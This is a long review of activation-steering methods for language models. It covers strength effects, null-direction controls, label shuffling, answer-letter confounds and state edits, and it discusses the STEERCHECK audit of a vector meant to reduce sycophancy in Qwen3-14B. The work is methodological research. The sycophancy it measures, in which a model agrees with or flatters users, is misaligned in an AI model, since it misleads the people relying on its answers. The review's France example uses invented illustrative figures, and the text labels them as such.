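One experiment tested whether the direction or the length of an activation carries a concept, using probes trained to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. The probes were about as accurate on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals, but did little better than guessing when given only the length. For these concepts, at least, the information is in the direction.

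The activation's length still affected how well the models worked. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The largest value tested was 1.2, so a longer activation might have worked better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that the extra length limits how much the disturbance grows. Each module rescales an activation before processing it, so lengthening the activation without changing its direction doesn't change what the next module processes. But it does make the outputs that later modules add to the activation relatively smaller.

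The fraction c doesn't determine the final direction either. If an activation starts with cosine k, steering changes the cosine to

(k + c) / √(1 + 2kc + c²).

With c = 0.35, an activation's cosine similarity to the added vector rises from zero to 0.33, or from 0.3 to 0.56. With c = 1, it rises from zero to 0.71, about the level at which Aparin and Gaintseva saw severe damage when they kept the activation's length fixed. With c = 4, it rises from zero to 0.97, so the added vector almost entirely determines the activation's direction.

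### When stronger steering has less effect

Wu, Zhao and Chen tested intervention strengths (c) up to 8 in their cross-family audit. The effect rose with strength, peaked and then fell. The peak came at low to intermediate strengths that differed between models.

An example from Llama-3.1-8B shows how narrow the useful range of strengths can be. When asked for a short everyday story, the unsteered model wrote about a woman looking out at her garden. With the Paris vector at c = 0.2, she looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model just repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

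*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why this happens. When αv is much longer than h, the rescaled activation is almost entirely v, whatever the prompt was. The paper proves that as α grows, the token scores approach those that v alone would produce.

They also predicted how the probabilities change before this limit, using a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As the strength increases, most tokens related to the concept should first become more likely, then less likely as a few tokens take up most of the probability. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same pattern. In the theory, the probabilities peak at a different strength for each prompt, so no single strength is best for all prompts.

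When they asked a judge model whether the steered answers contained the concept, however, the share that did mostly rose and then levelled off. This is compatible with the inverted U, because the two studies measured different things. A judge can still detect Paris in a text that repeats "Parisian", whereas the audit measured the probability of a few specific words, which falls when other tokens become more likely.

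### How steerability appeared to grow with model size

The audit also shows how an uncontrolled strength can produce a false result. It covers 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, but its main comparison uses five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion, to avoid mixing model families. Wu, Zhao and Chen first steered all five with unscaled vectors, one raw coefficient and a fixed operating point, and measured the probability of the target's first token. The effect grew steadily with model size. They built this procedure as a demonstration, and note that the steering literature had not claimed such a trend.

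The same raw coefficient gave some models more than twice the relative push that others received, because the concept vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length. This ratio had no clear relationship with model size, so it can't by itself explain a steady rise with size.

The measure of success also affected the comparison. The same increase in a token's score can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% in one model and from 10% to 45% in another, only because the starting probabilities differ. Steering toward Paris would also count as a success if it made all city names more likely.

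Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore switched to

log p(target words) − log p(control words),

where the control words for Paris come from its partner, Tokyo. They measured how steering changed this difference on six neutral prompts, such as "My favourite … is". To pass, a concept had to meet three conditions. Its own vector had to increase the difference, its partner's vector had to reduce it, and random vectors had to fail to increase it. The researchers judged these results against scores from shuffled labels or invented concepts.

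They conclude that the rise needed all three choices together (raw units, first-token probability and a fixed operating point), and that correcting any one of them removes it. Their evidence supports this only for correcting the measure of success, first-token probability. They compare raw with relative strength, and a fixed operating point with a selected one, but all four combinations use the corrected measure, and none has a statistically significant trend. With raw strength and a fixed operating point, the slope is 0.22 per doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.62, which only just includes zero. To show that correcting the units or the operating point is enough, they would need to make each change separately while keeping the first-token measure.

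### Choosing the layer and strength on other concepts

The operating point made a large difference to the audit's pass rates. The researchers first fixed it by hand, at two-thirds of the model's depth and c = 1. They then chose it on some concepts and scored the others, as described earlier:

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed by hand | Pass rate, chosen on other concepts | Average effect, chosen on other concepts |
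|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

With settings chosen on other concepts, at least 17 of the 24 concepts passed in every model, which is good evidence that steering generalises across concepts within the five categories. The results with fixed settings could give the impression that steering gets worse in larger models. The two columns of pass rates are not strictly comparable, because they come from different procedures. The hand-fixed rates are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that they come from the audit's earlier set of eight concepts.

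Every model did best at 80% of its depth, the deepest of the three layers searched, so a later layer might have worked even better. The search covered strengths from c = 0.25 to c = 4, and all but the lowest exceed 0.35, the strength at which the Paris story collapsed. The score rises with the gap between target and control words on short prompts, whether or not the model can still write, so the selected settings may be too strong for ordinary use.

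The average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from the smallest model to the largest, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 3.3, which is more than a quarter of the five models' average effect of 12. Wu, Zhao and Chen estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a rise of 0.3 per doubling.

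Even this interval is probably too narrow for a general claim about size. The researchers calculated it by resampling concepts, which treats the five models as fixed. But the models were trained separately, and across the three smallest the effect rises from 9.4 to 17.2 and then falls to 6.9. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, 0.30, with a 95% interval from about −3.7 to 4.3. The audit shows that steering works at every size tested, but not whether it gets stronger, gets weaker or stays the same as models grow.

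The effect was also above zero in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, ranging from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. These tests used fewer layers and strengths, and the models come from four families, so the differences in effect can't be attributed to model size.

In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people, 14.6 for cities, 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstractions. Concrete concepts scored higher overall, but animals scored almost as low as abstractions, so concreteness probably doesn't fully explain the differences. The choice of scoring words may also matter, since few words indicate freedom as clearly as "Eiffel" indicates Paris.

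Raj tested a different kind of held-out selection, choosing a layer and strength for each behaviour on one set of questions and then keeping them fixed for another. The study used four models released between 2023 and 2024 and limited how much steering could reduce accuracy on other tasks. Across 109 interventions, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. The settings therefore worked almost as well on new questions on average, although each was tuned to its own behaviour.

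The best layers in Raj's tests were at 35–52% of the depth in two Llama models and Mistral, and at 63–70% in Qwen2.5, all shallower than the 80% selected in the audit. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because Raj scored a choice between two answers and the audit scored the concept's own words. Since the best layer depends on the model and the task, a fair comparison between models should use the same rule for choosing the layer, even if the resulting layer differs between models.

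## What do random and shuffled directions show?

Researchers usually compare a concept vector with random vectors of the same length, so that the interventions are matched for strength. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, used this comparison to test a difference-in-means vector for explaining things by analogy. Adding the vector to Gemma-2-9B's activations raised the average score on 300 new prompts from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while adding random vectors left it at about 3.22. Subtracting the analogy vector made the analogies worse. Xu concluded that the effect was "intrinsic to the computed direction".

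Before these tests, though, Xu had to remove the part of the vector that pointed towards the word "Imagine". That part made up about 10% of the vector's length and dominated the text at high strengths. A vector that only promoted "Imagine" might also have beaten random vectors and, when subtracted, made analogies worse. Researchers need other comparisons to rule out explanations like this.

### Directions to compare with

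A comparison direction shares some properties with the tested vector and lacks others. If it has little effect, the shared properties aren't enough to explain what the tested vector does.

| Comparison | What it shares with the tested vector | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Strength | Any disturbance this strong has the effect |
| Random direction within the main activation subspace | Strength, and a place among the directions in which activations vary most | Any movement along these busy directions has the effect |
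| Label-shuffled direction | Strength, example texts and method of construction | The texts and method produce the effect even when the labels are wrong |
| Vector for another concept | Strength, method and a real concept | Any concept vector of this kind has the effect |
| Exact negative | Everything except the sign | The effect is the same whichever way the vector points |

Random directions can rule out the possibility that a model is merely responding to any large disturbance. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models had to report the position at which the researchers had injected a concept vector. When the researchers injected random directions of the same length instead, Qwen reported the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none, far less often than with concept vectors.

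Some random directions do affect the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared random directions with SAE features at three depths. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions had no consistent effect, but 5–10% changed the tone of the text, for example by making it "melancholic". A single random direction is a poor control because it doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used only one, which lowered the measured rate of "social" events by 7 to 8 percentage points at two high strengths. The tested vector still had a much larger effect.

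Random directions also don't reflect the uneven spread of real activations, which vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) discussed this problem. One solution is to draw random directions only from the subspace spanned by the first few principal components. Another is to draw them with the same covariance as the activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, instead averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The result is built like a difference-in-means vector, but the pairs have no concept in common.

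Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that, in Gemma-2-9B, turning an activation towards a vector for gender or wealth usually changed a later layer more than turning it equally far towards a random direction. A concept vector may therefore have a larger effect than random directions partly because it represents a concept at all, which is a reason to test vectors for other concepts too.

Vectors for other concepts are also much closer to the tested vector than random directions are. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the cosines between pairs of vectors for 500 concepts had a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times what random directions would give in that model's 5,376-dimensional activations. In a Qwen model tested in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), three non-random comparison vectors had larger effects than the vector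 for the target task.

The choice of the other concept affects how hard the test is. In the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, the Tokyo vector could lower the Paris score just by promoting Tokyo words. A vector for France or Lyon would be a harder test, because either might promote Paris words too.

Testing the exact negative separates the part of an effect that depends on sign from the part that doesn't. If E(v) is the effect of adding the vector and E(−v) the effect of subtracting it at the same strength, the two parts are

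(E(v) − E(−v)) / 2 and (E(v) + E(−v)) / 2.

General damage to the model should appear mainly in the second part. The test also reveals vectors that work backwards. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found that some vectors that detect a concept well suppress it when added. But the effect of a vector for "Imagine" would change sign too, so passing the test doesn't show which concept the vector represents. The test is useless for ablation because the formula contains v twice, so ablating −v has the same effect as ablating v.

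### Why random directions are easy to beat

Let u be a random direction of length one in a space of width d, and choose the axes so that the tested vector points along the first. The cosine between them is then u₁, the first entry of u. The squares of the d entries add up to one, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. Since u₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, its mean is zero and its standard deviation is

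√(1/d) = 1/√d.

In Llama-3-8B, where vectors have 4,096 entries, the cosine between a random direction and the concept vector has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Roughly 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, and a cosine of 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations from the mean. Drawing more random directions gives a better estimate of what nearly perpendicular directions do, but it practically never tests a direction that resembles the concept vector. The concept vector can therefore outperform the random directions even if thousands of other directions work just as well.

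### The STEERCHECK audit

*STEERCHECK* (Luo et al., August 2026) compares one vector with three kinds of null direction and measures how closely each null resembles it. The researchers built a difference-in-means vector meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. They added it at layer 28 and used 128 test items to measure the change in the model's preference for the intended answer over the sycophantic one. They repeated this with 320 random directions, 320 directions from the subspace of the first eight principal components, and 320 label-shuffled directions, all matched to the same KL divergence on neutral prompts.

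The tested vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. Random directions raised it by 1.12, which is 26.5% as much. The full comparison was:

| Null directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the tested vector | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
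| Label-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

At the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues set in advance, the vector beat the random and subspace directions but narrowly failed to beat the shuffled ones. The p-value is (1 + the number of null directions that did at least as well as the vector) divided by 321, which gives 5/321 = 0.0156 for the shuffled directions. The correction for making three comparisons triples the smallest p-value but doesn't change the largest, which is the one for the shuffled directions. The vector would have passed if two shuffled directions had done at least as well, instead of four.

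A random direction and its negative are equally likely to be drawn, so any effect that depends on sign cancels out of the average. The average of 1.12, which is 26.5% of the tested vector's 4.23, is therefore what a typical disturbance does to this score whichever way it points. Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 would not give the concept's contribution, because the exact negative of the tested vector lowered the score by 3.90. By the formulas above, the part of the tested vector's effect that depends on sign is 4.07, and the rest is only 0.17.

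Luo and colleagues also tested the items on which steering did worst. They took the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which is close to the 5th percentile, and checked whether it was better than the same figure for the null directions. It was −1.50, so the vector moved the score by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction on at least seven items, which the average effect does not show. The vector's figure was not significantly better than that of any of the three kinds of null direction, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. The researchers did not measure how good a vector would have to be to pass this test, so the failure is weak evidence against the vector's specificity.

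The audit counted as a success only if both tests passed against every kind of null direction, so its overall result was negative.

### How shuffled directions keep the concept

To make a shuffled direction, Luo and colleagues took the difference vector dᵢ from each of the n pairs of examples, reversed it with probability one half, and averaged:

v_shuf = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where εᵢ is +1 or −1.

Reversing a difference swaps the positive and negative labels in that pair. Shuffling the labels this way largely cancels the concept, but everything else in the vector also shrinks a great deal, and matching for strength scales what is left back up.

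Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference has a concept part of length 3 and an unrelated part of length 4 that points a different way in every pair. Averaging the differences with the correct labels keeps the concept part at 3, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving about 4/√100 = 0.4. With shuffled labels, the unrelated part is still about 0.4, but the concept part typically falls to 3/√100 = 0.3. The whole shuffled vector is then only about 0.5 long. Scaling it up about sixfold to match the original vector's length raises the concept part to 1.8, which is 60% of its original length.

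Some shuffles keep more of the concept than others. If 60 pairs keep their labels and 40 have them swapped, the concept part is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the shuffled vector's cosine with the concept is about 0.83.

The general formula follows the same steps. Let u be the tested vector scaled to length one, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of each difference that lies along it. The part of v_shuf along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. Because the signs are independent, its standard deviation is rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The length of v_shuf is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n, since the products between different pairs cancel on average. Dividing one by the other gives

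sd(cosine) ≈ A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

The √n no longer appears, so adding more pairs does not make shuffled directions less like the original. Their similarity depends on how much of each individual difference lies along the average. In the example, A is 3/5 = 0.6, and about 22% of shuffled directions would have a cosine above 0.5. For the real vector, A was 0.606, the measured standard deviation was 0.577, and 25.3% of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5. The four that outperformed the tested vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

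This also happened at layers other than 28. Luo and colleagues simulated 4,000 shuffles for each of 21 combinations of example set and layer. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it closely (correlation 0.979). All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models, so other model families may differ.

### Why the comparison is narrower but still valid

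The shuffled comparison is a randomisation test of the null hypothesis that swapping the labels within a pair makes no systematic difference. If that hypothesis is true, the original labelling is one of many equally likely ones, and it would rank this high by chance about 1.6% of the time. This holds no matter how closely the shuffled directions resemble the original direction.

The four shuffled directions are nearly copies of the tested vector, so if it does worse than they do, that isn't evidence that it is unspecific. The shuffled comparison tests whether the correct labels do better than random ones, which is narrower than testing whether the vector does better than directions that lack the concept.

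Even if the vector had passed the shuffling test, it could still have been a vector for "No" rather than for truthfulness. In the examples Luo and colleagues used to build it, the positive answers always began with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes", so shuffling breaks up the contrast in truthfulness and the contrast in first word together.

When all 960 null directions are pooled, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the tested vector had 73% of its effect, those at 0.49 had 85%, and those at 0.69 had 91%. At −0.88, the effect was −80%. Direction clearly matters, but a vector about 46 degrees away from the tested one had nearly as large an effect. This analysis was post hoc, and the three kinds of null direction differ in more than their cosine, so the percentages are only descriptive.

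Luo and colleagues also tested how sensitive their comparison was. They built artificial directions with a known cosine to the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Under a somewhat looser rule, directions with a cosine of 0.20 reliably beat all three kinds of null, but those with a cosine of 0.15 did not. The tested vector's cosine was 0.154, so the comparison may have been too insensitive to distinguish such a vector from the nulls.

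Retained alignment may also explain why shuffled directions were harder to beat than random ones in Raj's seven-behaviour study. The tested vectors beat the 97.5th percentile of random directions in 96% of the 109 interventions, but beat the 97.5th percentile of shuffled directions in only 72.5%. This difference doesn't appear in the average effects, which were almost zero for both kinds of direction, because a shuffle and its reverse are equally likely, so strong effects in opposite directions cancel.

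Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, relied heavily on scrambled labels. The study gave models a question with a hint that named a wrong answer, then asked them to explain why they had chosen that answer. Eftekharizadeh ablated a direction for the option named in the hint and measured whether the start of the explanation shifted as it would after a different hint. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shift was only 0.28% as large as the shift from changing the hint, but it was reliably larger than the shift from ablating random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Directions built with scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the shift from the original direction.

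Eftekharizadeh takes this to mean that the effect was not specific to the hint. That may be right, but the scrambled directions could also have worked because they still resembled the original. Ablation makes this more of a problem, because ablating a direction whose cosine with the original is −0.8 removes as much of the original as ablating one whose cosine is 0.8. Reporting the cosines would help distinguish the two explanations.

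The study checked how much each intervention changed the activations, which most other studies don't do. Ablating vectors of equal length doesn't produce equal changes, because the size of the change is the size of the activation's projection onto the vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the scrambled directions changed the activations about as much as ablating the original, so the comparison was fair in this respect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the hint's direction passed every preset test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the projection with its value under another hint. But this intervention moved the activations about three times as far with the hint's direction as with the scrambled directions, and twelve times as far as with the random ones, which could account for the pass.

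### Other behaviours, new data and users who are right

Luo and colleagues ran positive controls, with 512 items and 999 null directions of each kind, to check whether any vector could pass all the comparisons in *STEERCHECK*. If none could, the failure of the sycophancy vector would be uninformative. A vector for continuing English text in French passed every comparison in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both on average and for the worst-affected items. A vector for avoiding toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The passes were fragile, since none survived a sensitivity analysis that let the odds of the two labellings depart from even by a factor of 1.10.

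These controls also used a different shuffle, which reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. If the concept is equally strong in every pair, this shuffle cancels it completely. The 25.3% figure therefore doesn't apply to these controls.

In a separate study, the researchers repeated the main audit with 1,024 new test items built from claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In Qwen3-14B, the vector moved the score by 0.37 in the intended direction, and the negated vector moved it by 0.90 in the opposite direction. The effect did not replicate in DeepSeek, and the vector moved the score by 0.13 in the wrong direction in Gemma-3-27B. Steering did not reliably increase the number of correct choices in any of the three models, and no model passed the full set of comparisons.

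In a further test, Luo and colleagues varied whether the user was right. A vector that makes a model contradict everyone would look truthful if the user were always wrong. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who gets the fact wrong and one from a user who gets it right. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek by each model's preference between complete answer choices and by the probability of correct and incorrect continuations.

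Steering improved the score with users who were wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also lowered the score with users who were correct by more than the 0.10 the researchers had allowed, which suggests that the vector partly made the models oppose the user. In the fourth, which scored Qwen's preference between answer choices, the score rose for both kinds of user, but the model got one fewer answer right out of 64 when the user was wrong.

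No null direction in the audit could have revealed this problem. A vector for disagreeing with people can beat random, subspace and shuffled directions, and subtracting it will make the model more agreeable. To find out what a vector represents, we need test items on which the competing interpretations predict different answers.

Three people also rated the models' written answers to the same prompts without knowing which intervention had produced them. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with a lower confidence bound of 5, and did not reduce it when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain when the user was wrong was less than 2 points and could easily be chance. The scores had ranked the models the other way round, with Qwen ahead. The models stopped after 64 tokens, usually mid-answer, so the ratings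 cover only the start of each reply. An automatic judge produced many more ratings, but its agreement with the human raters fell short of the preset standard, so Luo and colleagues treated its ratings as exploratory.

*STEERCHECK*'s main evidence, including the 26.5% and the relation between cosine and effect, comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model. It shows that retained alignment can matter a lot, but not how often it changes the result of a steering study.

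### A worked design for one concept

Suppose a researcher wants to test a vector for France. She collects 200 pairs of sentences that are identical except that one names France and the other names another country, and averages the differences. She chooses the layer and strength using other countries, then keeps them fixed.

For the test, she writes 100 new prompts that leave the country open, such as "The capital of the country she moved to is". The score is the log probability of the French answer minus the average log probability of the matching answers for ten other European countries. A vector for Europe in general would therefore raise the score only slightly.

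She compares the France vector with its exact negative, 999 random directions, 999 directions from the main activation subspace, 999 shuffled directions, and vectors made the same way for 40 other countries, which should include close neighbours such as Belgium. She matches the strength of every direction by KL divergence and records its cosine similarity with the France vector.

With 999 directions of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.003 after correcting for three comparisons. With 40 countries, the smallest possible value is 1/41, or about 0.024, so in that case the size of the gap is more informative than a strict threshold.

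Invented results that would support direction specificity might look like this:

| Direction | Change in the France score |
|---|---|
| France vector | +3.0 |
| Exact negative | −2.5 |
| Random, 99th percentile | +0.4 |
| Main subspace, 99th percentile | +1.0 |
| Shuffled, 99th percentile | +2.6 |
| Shuffled with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, highest | +0.5 |
| Best of the 40 other countries (Belgium) | +0.9 |

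The France vector scores clearly higher than every comparison except the highest-scoring shuffled directions, which are the ones that resemble it. If Belgium had scored +2.8, the vector might represent French-speaking countries. If the exact negative had scored +2.5, the effect would have been a general disturbance. If shuffled directions with cosines near zero had scored +2.5, the sentences or the averaging would have caused the effect.

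If the France vector had failed against the shuffled directions, the researcher could not yet have concluded that it was unspecific. She could first have planted directions of known alignment, as Luo and colleagues did, to find out how well aligned a vector must be to pass. She could also have reversed exactly half of the pairs in every shuffle, which removes most of the concept that shuffled directions retain. But the original labelling reverses none of the pairs, so it falls outside this restricted set and the p-value is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

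Even the results in the table would not show that this is the only direction for France, because a vector 45 degrees away might do almost as well. To show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it, the researcher would have to remove or clamp the direction while the model answers ordinary questions about France. The vector might also represent the form of the answers rather than the country. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found vectors that beat random directions but mostly followed the answer letters used to build them. The comparisons also don't test selectivity, because they all use the France score.

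## Does the intervention change the concept or only the form of the answer?

Comparison with null directions can show that an effect depends on the direction, but not that it concerns the intended concept. In *STEERCHECK*, for example, part of the sycophancy vector's effect was to make models disagree with users who were right.

Researchers have tested three general rival explanations. The vector may make an answer label, such as "B", more likely. It may amplify whichever answer was already likely. Or it may put the model into a state it never normally enters, which changes the answer without changing any value the model computes with.

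### Answer letters

Many steering studies build their vectors from multiple-choice questions. If the answers that show the concept always have the same letter, the difference in means contains both the concept and the letter.

Gao and colleagues developed Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation to separate changes in the concept from changes in the form of the answer. It keeps the vector fixed and changes which letter stands for which answer. Their main data came from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking the food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

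A simplified version with two options shows the logic. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for "expected" from questions in which A means taboo and B means expected. She tests it on the chef and the engineer, first with the original letters and then with the letters swapped. If the vector is strong enough to determine the answer, the two explanations predict:

| Item and letters | Unsteered answer | If the vector follows the meaning | If the vector follows the letter |
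|---|---|---|---|
| Chef, original | B (expected) | B (expected) | B (expected) |
| Engineer, original | A (taboo) | B (expected) | B (expected) |
| Chef, swapped | A (expected) | A (expected) | B (taboo) |
| Engineer, swapped | B (taboo) | A (expected) | B (taboo) |

The explanations always predict the same answer with the original letters, so more questions of this kind would not help tell them apart. When the letters are swapped, the explanations predict opposite answers for both items.

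Gao and colleagues tested four models from 2024 with three answer options. They measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of one answer relative to another, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, the effect was 4.63. When the letters were assigned in the five other possible ways, the effect was still 3.00 to 4.13 on the original letters but only −0.97 to 2.18 on the intended meaning.

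The researchers also reordered the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the vector's effect followed the symbol more than its row. The effect carried over to the corresponding new symbols but was much weaker. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen was an exception to the main finding, since its vector had a larger effect on the meaning (2.20) than on the symbol (1.55) across all these conditions.

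The unsteered models chose the right label only about half the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time, so they might have relied on letters because the task was hard for them. But the symbol effect was also larger on average for the questions that each model answered correctly under all six letter assignments.

The letter probably enters the vector because the researchers read the activations at the last token before the answer, which is also where Ye and colleagues found the best steering vectors. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model has already processed the options by that token and is about to output a letter. A vector read at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, had almost no effect on the letter. But its effect on the meaning was also less than half that of the last-token vector, so reading the activations earlier did not produce a cleaner vector for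 the concept.

Gao and colleagues then calculated the directions in which small changes to the activation most affect the choice between letters. The part of the vector along the main few of these directions had 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1.0% of the letter effect and showed no strong effect on the meaning either.

Averaging the vectors from all six letter assignments worked better. Rescaled to the original length, the average vector followed the meaning more than the symbol in Llama and Gemma as well as Qwen, and followed the symbol only slightly more in Mistral. Its effect fell from 4.62 to 1.26 with the original letters but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models answered in words. Researchers who tested only the original letters would therefore have rejected the better vector.

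The results varied between tasks. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors again followed the letters on average, though not in Qwen. In a test of whether actions are bad, OK or good, they followed the meaning under all five new assignments. The test of actions used middle layers in three of the four models, while the other tests used layers at about 75% of the depth. On NormBank, the letter effect overtook the meaning effect only after the middle layers, so the choice of layer may explain the difference between tasks.

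A vector can shift a model's choice between options according to their meaning and still fail to change what the model writes. Gao and colleagues retested three of the vectors from Panickssery and colleagues' method on Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly raised the score of the refusing option, and swapping the option letters hardly changed this. But when the models wrote their own answers, refusal did not increase (−0.13 on a 10-point scale). The sycophancy vector produced no gain on multiple-choice questions but raised sycophancy in written answers by 1.11. The two tests used different steering strengths, so their effect sizes aren't comparable, but the results show that a multiple-choice test can't replace a test of written behaviour.

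### Answers the model already favours

If a model usually prefers correct answers, a vector that strengthens its existing preferences will look like a vector for correctness. Yu, Li and colleagues argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that this explains many probing and steering results for correctness, safety and social bias.

An answer basin is the set of all texts that give the same answer to a question. For example, "4" and "two plus two makes four" belong to one basin. The basin's mass is the total probability of these texts:

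m(a) = Σ P(y), summed over every text y that gives answer a.

Let m′ be the mass after steering and G(a) = log(m′(a)/m(a)) the answer's gain. Then for two answers,

log(m′(a)/m′(b)) = log(m(a)/m(b)) + G(a) − G(b).

This equation is true by definition. The hypothesis is that, for vectors of this kind, G is larger for whichever answer starts with more mass.

A hypothetical example shows how the average could mislead. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and steering raises both probabilities to the power of 1.5 and rescales them to sum to one. A correct answer that starts at 70% rises to 78%, and one that starts at 30% falls to 22%. If 80 of 100 questions are of the first kind and 20 are of the second, the average probability of the correct answer rises by about 5 percentage points. The vector appears to promote correctness, although it lowers the probability of the correct answer on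 every question the model was already getting wrong.

To test the hypothesis, Yu and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a 2025 model, on questions about social bias and safety. They built one vector for each dataset by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones. They then applied each vector to new questions, which they split into those where the correct answer was initially more likely than the wrong one and those where it was less likely. On both datasets, the correct answer gained more in the first group and the wrong answer gained more in the second.

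The same vector therefore favoured correct or wrong answers depending on which the model initially gave higher probability. But the vector was built only from questions on which the correct answer was already more probable, so those questions could not separate correctness from probability. When the researchers used questions on which the wrong answer was more probable, still subtracting wrong-answer activations from correct-answer ones, the resulting vectors pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection. This suggests that much of the difference between the activations comes from probability. A stricter test would build the vector from equal numbers of both kinds of question and then steer with it.

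Yu and colleagues also trained probes to rank answers by the probability the model assigned them, using only pairs of wrong answers. On a set of four-option science questions, the answer these probes ranked highest was still correct 70–83% of the time, depending on the model. A probe can therefore pick out correct answers by detecting which answers the model assigns a high probability.

Other results suggest that probability isn't the full explanation. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, the researchers trained a correctness probe only on problems where the correct answer was less common than a wrong one. A probe that tracked only probability should have learned to score rare answers higher. On new problems, the trained probe still identified the correct answer 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a probe trained on problems where the correct answer was the most common.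 The paper's subtitle, "We are not probing or steering concepts", is therefore too strong.

The hypothesis also applies only when the model answers a question or gives a label such as "correct" or "safe". It can't explain the successful concept swaps in Claude, which made an initially unlikely answer such as "Beijing" the model's first choice. It might explain some cases where steering moved Llama 2's answers the wrong way. Sorting the questions by the model's initial preference, as Yu and colleagues did, would test this without any new vectors.

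### States the model does not normally enter

A vector may change the answers it should without changing a value that the model computes with. Shih, Winnicki and Darve examined this distinction in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

Suppose a model is tracking whether a switch is on or off. It has just written that the switch is off, and the next instruction is either "flip" or "leave". A researcher edits the activations to represent "on" but doesn't change the text. If the model computes from the edited value, it should write "on" after "leave" and "off" after "flip". A vector that only promotes the word "on" would produce "on" after either instruction.

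Shih and colleagues ran a more complicated version of this test. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves, and they flipped this bit in the activations at the token where the model had just written it. The next bit the model wrote was the one the move should produce from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Similar edits in random subspaces achieved this in about 2% of cases.

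When the researchers changed the move, the next bit changed to match. They also copied in an activation from a run where a different move had led to a different result. The model usually applied the current move to the copied state instead of repeating the other run's result, so the edit had supplied a state rather than an answer.

The edit didn't work in the original model or in one trained to give only the final state, although a probe could read the written bit perfectly in both. Training the model to write out every state had made it use the bit. The main results also held for Mistral-7B after the same training. They show that language models can have editable variables of this kind, but not how often they arise in ordinary training.

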